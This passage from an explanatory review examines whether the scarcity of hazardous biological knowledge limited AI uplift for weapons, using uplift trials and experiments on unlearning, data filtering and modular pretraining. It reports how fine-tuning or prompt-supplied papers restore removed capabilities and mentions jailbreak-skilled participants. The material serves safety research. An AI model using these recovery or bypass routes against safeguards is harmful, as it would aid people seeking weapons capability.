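The existing evidence is indirect because it comes from ESM3 and Evo 2, which were trained on proteins and DNA rather than ordinary text. Their developers left out some data on viruses, and both models then did poorly on related tasks. The remaining biology data evidently wasn't enough to make up for what was missing, which counts against the idea that a model can infer any missing knowledge from related data.

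Casper and colleagues find that filtering whole scientific fields out of a language model's training data has given more durable protection than filtering out niche topics. This may be because a model can infer a missing niche topic from related text, but narrow filters may also miss some of the documents they target. Better filters would help with missed documents, whereas preventing inference would require removing more of the neighbouring science, including parts that legitimate users need.

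### Keeping nuclear knowledge scarce on purpose

Scarcity can be deliberate. When American scientists realised that an atomic bomb was possible, those doing early research on fission voluntarily withheld results, according to *Security Classification of Information*. Congress later wrote secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of protected information called Restricted Data.

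Most government information is secret only if an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson explain that under the 1954 version of the Act, certain nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student who has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to disclose it.

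In 1979 the government used the Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing Morland's article. It accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time. A court granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine published the article.

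Zhang and Henderson think the law could also cover a language model that assembles weapon designs from public sources. An open-weight model might count as restricted if users could retrieve such information from its weights. But they doubt that restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct secrets, and suggest that governments may have to concentrate on later steps, as Phillips's advice about plutonium did.

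Nuclear secrets have leaked, but officials are responsible for protecting them, whereas nobody is responsible for keeping a fact rare when it happens to appear on only a few web pages. Officials define what is secret, decide who may see it and can act when protection fails. When Steven Chu was Energy Secretary, his department told Congress that some weapons design information was inadequately protected after leaving the Restricted Data category and asked for the power to put such information back, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*.

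### Tiered access to biological data

Most biological data is open, and current proposals would restrict only a small part of it. These proposals mainly concern specialised models that learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, not chatbots. Some developers of these models already leave data out voluntarily. In February 2025, the team behind Evo 2 announced that it had excluded data on pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms (Euronews, 2026).

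Voluntarily excluding hazardous data from training has two weaknesses. Other people can fine-tune an open model on the excluded data if it is still online. Developers also have no expert guidance on which data to exclude, so some are making their best guess, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

Pannu is one of the researchers who propose controlling the data itself. Their proposal appeared in the journal *Science* in early 2026 as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe the same framework, which they had presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it:

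| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users, with hardware keys |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use, with work in a secure research environment |
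| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Screening in advance, with work in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and only results that pass a check can leave. A scientist could train a model there but couldn't take away its weights if the training data was highly hazardous. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and they would have a guaranteed deadline for a decision and a right to appeal.

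The framework covers only new data, which may be where it can help most. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) identify a shortage of functional data, which records what a biological sequence does, as a current barrier to more capable models. They also note that automated laboratories can do a growing share of the work of producing this data.

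This shortage is currently accidental and likely to shrink. If nobody intervenes, it will end once laboratories have published enough measurements, without anyone having decided that it should. The proposed rules would require someone to make that decision for each hazardous dataset before it was created. They would apply to every developer, including those who would never filter their own training data, but would not address hazardous details in the ordinary text that chatbots learn from.

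Similar proposals followed in 2026. EBRC (2026), an engineering-biology consortium, argues in a policy memo that AI models able to combine data from many repositories make coordinated access controls necessary for the first time. In August, RAND, a research organisation, recommended nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that a tiered system should let legitimate scientists keep access to the datasets most open to misuse.

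### Objections from open science

Secrecy does more harm in biology than in weapons design, because far more people have a good use for the data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. It also reports doubts that excluding pathogen data would greatly limit dangerous abilities, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

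The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) makes the more basic objection that nobody can say in advance which data is risky. Researchers can seldom tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction, so they can't remove the data points that would help a model predict greater virulence while keeping those that help it confirm that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. The alternative, withholding large amounts of data, would hinder useful research.

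Bloomfield and colleagues partly concede this. They describe their levels as hypotheses to test and assume that functional data is especially important for dangerous abilities. Yet some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach generalises, the framework will need revision, possibly to restrict much more data. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, likewise considers it an open question whether controls can be limited to data on human pathogens or must cover broader sets of biological data.

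An outbreak would be the hardest test of these controls. The *Science* proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during one, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that a panel might not have acted quickly enough in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells, and vaccine makers chose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research could have fallen under levels 3 and 4, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread. The essay supports controls in principle but calls for an exception that doesn't have to wait for a committee.

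Ordinary delays also matter. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists find some of the decisions arbitrary. Deadlines and appeals might prevent this in the United States, but developers anywhere could still train models on data that a laboratory in another country posts openly. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

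## Did missing knowledge keep models from helping with weapons?

If a model lacks hazardous knowledge, people who use it should do no better at weapons-related tasks than people with an ordinary search engine. Researchers call the difference between the two groups uplift. They have measured it with written plans, exam questions and real laboratory work.

The trials described here all concern biology, and chemistry gets less attention. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it ran no chemical tests of its own and relied partly on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes.

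### The first studies

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested the models of summer 2023 for RAND. Twelve teams of three played attackers, and each had seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, which the researchers combined as

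viability = √(biological score × operational score)

so that clever tactics couldn't make up for impossible biology. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with models 3.30, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

Three extra teams, all with access to models, showed how much a team's members mattered. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last. A team skilled at jailbreaking got the highest score, 5.24, although its shorter review probably inflated that score. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success in biology mainly to careful reading of published papers, not to the model.

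OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with GPT-4. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

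Neither study shows that the models lacked the knowledge. One of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. OpenAI gave the biologists in its study a version that didn't refuse, but gave the students the ordinary one. The samples were small, and OpenAI acknowledged it could have detected only very large effects. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the limitations of both studies made their findings inconclusive.

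### Models pass the experts on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025 by the non-profit SecureBio and collaborators, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Many include images, and none contain explicitly hazardous material. In the hardest format, each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With four statements, a random guess is right one time in 16.

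SecureBio gave three dozen expert virologists questions from their own specialities. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues, and they averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them, according to METR (2026). By May 2026, the latest models were scoring 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even a model made for programming, whose developers had little obvious reason to teach it virology, scored about as well as the experts.

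The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting. But on 108 open-ended written questions about fixing common laboratory protocols, every model tested scored below 42%, the median score of 19 PhD scientists.

Like RAND's, Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 tested written plans. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only the internet averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with the stronger Opus 4 averaged 63%. Both models had their safeguards removed. Opus 4 users scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group, though every plan still contained critical failures. The exact ratio is uncertain with groups this small, and there was little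 to compare it with, since Anthropic was the only one of seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) with a human uplift trial listed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without access to AI models on eight sets of written and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between internet access alone and internet access plus several leading models. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did the computer tasks, each under only one of these conditions. Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, while the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5.

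On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, slightly above the experts' 22.2%. These figures come from very few people, but the difference is large. Most participants with models also gave no sign of difficulty getting around the safeguards.

One task, a long virology design exercise, had a different result. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the internet-only group scored 58.2% while the group with models scored 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, models usually help novices partly by giving them access to published knowledge that is hard to find. This result is less reliable than the others because the participants' instructions were missing a section and the models refused some requests.

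### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence about practical work comes from a trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represent the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading models without safety filters. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour course on using language models.

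Only four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. In one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

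The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that so few people completed all three core tasks that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Suppose novices succeed at each task 40% of the time without a model and 50% with one. Then 6.4% would complete all three without a model and 12.5% with one. The model would nearly double the success rate, but in groups of this size that would mean about ten people instead of five, and chance could easily hide the difference.

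The result still surprised people who study the subject. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

### Why paper and laboratory disagree

The usual explanation for the difference between the written and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of practitioners. The VCT covers some of it, but test-takers don't have to handle a pipette or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

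Participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a working virus is harder than just putting genetic material into cells.

But tacit knowledge explains less than one might expect. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which experts had thought novices would find difficult without a mentor. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a much smaller pilot, with eight people, in which novices also did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude.

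Tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, because the models did worst at a task that depended heavily on information. Participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, which meant comparing sequences and choosing the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's November 2026 article *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

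These errors are an accidental gap, and probably a temporary one. Legitimate laboratories also need to design DNA sequences correctly, so developers can earn money by fixing the errors. A model can also use specialised software to check its work. Hong and colleagues note that biology systems released since the trial make far fewer errors in analysing sequences.

Some of the difficulty comes from the person asking. Experts write VCT questions, and they know which details matter and describe them in technical terms. A novice with a failed experiment may not notice the important detail or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although images might have helped a model identify the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best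 model scored 49.2% alone, while assisted novices averaged 25.3%.

It is unclear how much people would gain from better training in using models. In the Active Site trial, people who used models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not help much either. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45% on a set of harmless but unusual biology questions, and taking its best answer from 30 attempts would have raised that to 81%. But Anthropic used the average to judge risk, because an attacker wouldn't know which answer was best.

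Other barriers lie outside the model. An attacker needs materials, equipment and a place to work, all of which Active Site supplied. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that the later stages require physical work with many chances to fail. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.8%. If a model raises the chance of success to 90% for two of those steps, the overall chance rises to 2.5%, which is still low but more than three times as high. A model's help can therefore matter even when practical barriers keep most people from succeeding.

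Practical barriers don't stay fixed either. Anthropic notes that DNA synthesis is getting cheaper and that standard kits have made some laboratory work easier. Anyone relying on these barriers is relying on the state of biotechnology, which can change even if the model stays the same.

### Did rarity protect anyone?

Early models may have given little help with weapons because the necessary knowledge was rare in their training text, in which case that rarity protected people for several years. Or practical difficulty and the general weakness of early models may have provided most of the protection, and rarity added little.

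The novices' VCT scores support the first reading. If practical virology were easy to look up, novices with internet access would have scored higher than 5.1%, and experts higher than 22%. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that getting one combined answer is very different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Users of an early model that couldn't supply the pieces still had to search for them.

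Models' knowledge of biological weapons may also have improved more slowly than their knowledge of virology in general. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the experts on the VCT to comfortably above them within a year. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17, while two earlier models had each beaten them on 18. The difference could be because detailed writing about weapons is much rarer than published virology. However, Anthropic considered the human grading of these questions unreliable, and 33 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

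The second reading has more support. Mouton and colleagues concluded that their models' worrying answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet. OpenAI found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice through a quick search, and thought that access to a laboratory and expertise were more likely to be the bottlenecks. Despite the apparent conflict, these findings can be consistent with the low VCT scores, because a protocol may be easy to find even when it is hard to find out why it failed in a particular experiment.

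Biological attacks were also rare long before chatbots existed, so gaps in models' knowledge can't explain why attacks were rare then. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that records only 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks over 50 years. Few people want to commit such an attack, and fewer still have the necessary skills.

Claude's rapid improvement on the VCT also suggests that the earlier model was weak at learning or using what its training text contained, since the published literature on virology can't have changed enough in a year to explain the result. But developers may have bought expert answers to fill gaps in the literature, in which case the scarcity of published information did limit the earlier model. We can't tell from public test scores which explanation is right.

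Rarity probably added little protection against novices. Models from mid-2025 knew far more practical virology than those from 2023, yet about 95% of the novices who used them still failed the core laboratory tasks, so giving the earlier models the same knowledge probably wouldn't have helped many more novices succeed. Rarity may have mattered more for trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills and might lack only a few facts. None of these trials tested them in a laboratory. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but only the biologists had the version that didn't refuse.

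A better experiment would vary knowledge and general ability separately, using a harmless project. Four groups of participants would use either an older model or a current one, with or without a collection of the relevant papers. If the papers made the older model nearly as useful as the current one, its main weakness was missing knowledge. If it remained unhelpful with the papers, its main weakness was something else. Including both novices and trained biologists would show whether missing facts matter more to people who already have the practical skills.

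Even that experiment would measure how much models help, not how much harm was prevented. To measure prevented harm, investigators would need records of real attempts, including conversations with models and evidence of what each person tried next. If someone with the skills and materials gave up because they couldn't get a fact from a model or find it elsewhere, the fact's rarity protected people. Rarity wasn't what protected people if the person had the fact but couldn't get the materials or make their experiment work.

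## Does removing a capability on purpose hold up better?

A developer can deliberately keep a model from knowing about a subject, instead of counting on the subject being rare. They can erase the knowledge from a finished model or stop the model from learning it during pretraining.

Researchers test how well a removal holds up by trying to reverse it, as an attacker would. They fine-tune the model on the removed subject until it does as well as an unmodified model, and record how much data, computing time or money this takes. Most of them use harmless subjects, such as medicine or general biology, in place of dangerous ones, and test models much smaller than the leading ones.

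### Scrambling what a model already knows

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Each layer of the model turns text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to predict the next token. An unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes the model on two kinds of text. For text about the unwanted subject, the training pushes the representations towards a random list of numbers, which leaves later layers with little information they can use. For other text, the training penalises changes to the representations so that the model keeps its other abilities.

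Circuit breaking is similar but has no random target. It adds small sets of extra weights at several layers. These turn the representation of harmful text at right angles to the original, so that nothing remains along the old direction for later layers to use.

Both methods can make a model look ignorant, but fine-tuning soon brings the knowledge back. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, or about 13 million tokens of biology, the model was as good at biology as an unmodified one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that adapted such a model for an innocent purpose could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

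O'Brien and colleagues think that methods applied after pretraining rarely change a model's underlying knowledge very deeply. If they are right, an unlearned model resembles the models that stored facts about Wikipedia subjects but failed to recall them. The knowledge is still in the weights, and a little training makes it usable again.

### Leaving documents out

Data filtering avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons.

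The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and rejects those that seem to be about the unwanted subject rather than ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents skip the second stage, so filtering takes less than 1% as much computation as training.

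The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the final part, where specialist text has more weight. A weaker version used the classifier in the final part only and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Both versions removed a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter catches 98% of the documents it should, but that more than half of those it flags are false alarms.

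O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model with the weaker filter scored 33.9%, against 25% for guessing. When the models had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On four tests of general ability, the weaker filter changed scores by about 2 points at most, and three of the four scores rose.

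The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't restore any of the missing knowledge.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model mostly prevented this, so the two methods work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

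Training the filtered models on documents full of false biology didn't make them reliably harder to retrain, and it often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. Filtering toxic or harmful content out of the training text didn't make models consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

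Anthropic has tried filtering too. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% relative reduction in harmful knowledge. The absolute change was smaller than this suggests. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the 33% counts only the part above the 25% that guessing would earn:

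(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so filtering had little to remove. Chen and colleagues didn't test how easily fine-tuning would restore that knowledge.

Their results show how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. They compared six methods for spotting harmful documents, and a large model that followed written instructions was the most accurate on test documents. But when they used it to recheck the documents a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest this happened because real web pages differed too much from the test documents, which other models had written.

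### Leaving out single tokens

A document can be mostly harmless and still contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, a case recalled by Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

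1. Label a sample of text. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match a topic that people can name. Rathi and Radford found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".
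2. Train a small, cheap classifier on these labels and run it over the whole pretraining corpus. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.
3. Train the model without learning from the medical tokens. In one version, the model can still read them but never practises predicting them. In the other, called token removal, a placeholder also takes their place in the text.

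Token removal made the largest model so much worse at medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how little the model learned, not how hard it is to teach. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, the one with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one unlearned with RMU to catch up with an unfiltered model. The one with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

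Token filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Developers can partly compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but the model also loses some of its other abilities.

In this experiment, the model with token removal could still recognise medical questions despite lacking knowledge of the subject. After training to refuse them, it did so about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. A developer could therefore train a model to refuse dangerous requests as well as removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

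### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Labelling errors are a problem for any filter, because the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues propose a method called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which is designed to tolerate some errors. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups:

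- When the text is clearly about the unwanted subject, the training algorithm works out how it would adjust every weight, but then adjusts only the reserved ones.
- When the text is clearly about something else, the model has to predict it with the reserved part switched off, so it learns to manage without that part.
- When the label is uncertain, the model trains in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

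The method tolerates labelling errors because once the reserved part has learned some biology from the labelled text, unlabelled biology text mostly changes the same weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million tokens of Spanish.

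In the Wikipedia experiment, on a 254-million-parameter model, restoring biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of training after SGTM. It took 85 million after a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million after a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM was as durable as the stricter filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences, but it needed about 5% more training computation to reach the same general ability.

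*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its models have separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and switch it off for everyone else, without training two models. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering when the labels were accurate, and clearly better when half of them were missing. On the removed subjects, the modular model performed like an ordinary model after 60% of its training, while the filtered model performed like an ordinary model after 85%.

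Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data, so we can't conclude much from their results about an attacker with plenty of data. Confining a capability to modules also doesn't protect an open-weight release unless the developer deletes those modules first.

### Training against the subject

Filtering withholds lessons on a subject, but it doesn't oppose what the model learns about it indirectly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the removed documents to use as negative examples. They took out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical documents of all. The rule for that step is

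new weights = Update(θ, ∇L(θ); c × η)

Here θ stands for the current weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of an ordinary step. The factor c makes the suppression step larger, by three to five times in the main experiments. L is the negative of the usual prediction error on medical text, and ∇L(θ) is its gradient, which shows how L changes as each weight changes. "Update" is one step of the training algorithm, which always tries to make L smaller. Since L is the error with its sign reversed, making L smaller makes the error larger. With the simplest training algorithm, and writing E for the prediction error, the rule becomes

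new weights = θ + c × η × ∇E(θ)

An ordinary training step has a minus sign in the same place and no c.

This kind of training tends to damage general abilities as well when it is used on a finished model. When it is used during pretraining, the ordinary training steps in between probably repair much of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi found little change in general ability, though the models did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

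At 1.03 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered one. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed.

Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data, and equals about 300 papers at 7,000 tokens each. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that fine-tuning undid every method they tested.

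### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Developers left some of the available data on viruses out of the training sets for the protein model ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 on the unfiltered data for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

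Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training the same model design, ESM-2, on filtered and unfiltered data at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. One practical test is to have them predict how a mutation affects a protein and compare the predictions with laboratory measurements.

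Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect on predicting mutations was clear only in the two largest models. But continued training on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance at every size. In the most expensive case, recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, which would cost $47 to $79.

When Maiwald and colleagues filtered some families of viruses out of the training data, the models generally stayed as good as before on the families that weren't filtered. An attacker may also be able to recover part of the removed capability without any viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations, although the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model.

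### Do larger models outgrow a deliberate gap?

Accidental gaps in knowledge tend to shrink as models grow, but deliberate ones seem to widen, at least compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for viral proteins. Roland and colleagues found it for their dual-use subjects in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

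Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because a small model uses most of its capacity for the general structure of language, which it can learn from any text, so filtering out one subject makes little difference. In their account, a larger model also has room for specialist knowledge, so it learns the subject when its training data is unfiltered.

This comparison can be too reassuring, because the harm a model can do depends on its own capabilities, not on how far it lags behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Filtered protein models also improved with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.071 with filtering and by 0.196 without it. A large enough filtered model might therefore pass a dangerous level that a smaller unfiltered model never reached, even though the gap between filtered and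 unfiltered models of the same size had widened.

The trend may not continue either. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. None of these experiments used a language model with more than 7 billion parameters, and the leading models are probably hundreds of times larger.

### Why the recovery costs disagree

The published recovery costs for document filtering alone range from 100,000 tokens to hundreds of millions:

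| Study | Removal method | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed to match an unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | RMU | 254 million | 13 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | Document filtering | 254 million | 85–92 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | SGTM | 254 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering, then RMU | 1.03 billion | 0.15 million |
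| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering with suppression | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion | up to 1.4 billion |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering | 6.9 billion | resisted up to about 300 million |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study measured recovery. Shilov and colleagues trained their unmodified model on text that included Wikipedia's biology articles, then tested on more articles of the same kind. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, and the attacker had to put back two-thirds as much. Glarou and Jaggi trained on educational web pages but tested on medical papers. Their filter removed a fifth of about 20 billion tokens, but fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens of papers made up for it. That is too little text to teach the model all the medicine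 it had missed. More likely, it taught the model how medical papers are written, which the unfiltered model had little training in either.

Results on exam questions support this reading. The suppressed model was still behind the filtered one on medical questions long after its score on medical papers had recovered. Maiwald and colleagues also found that the computation needed for recovery depends on which ability is measured. Their largest model needed 4.8 to 7.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to recover the ability to predict mutations, and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ to recover the ability to fill in hidden parts of viral proteins.

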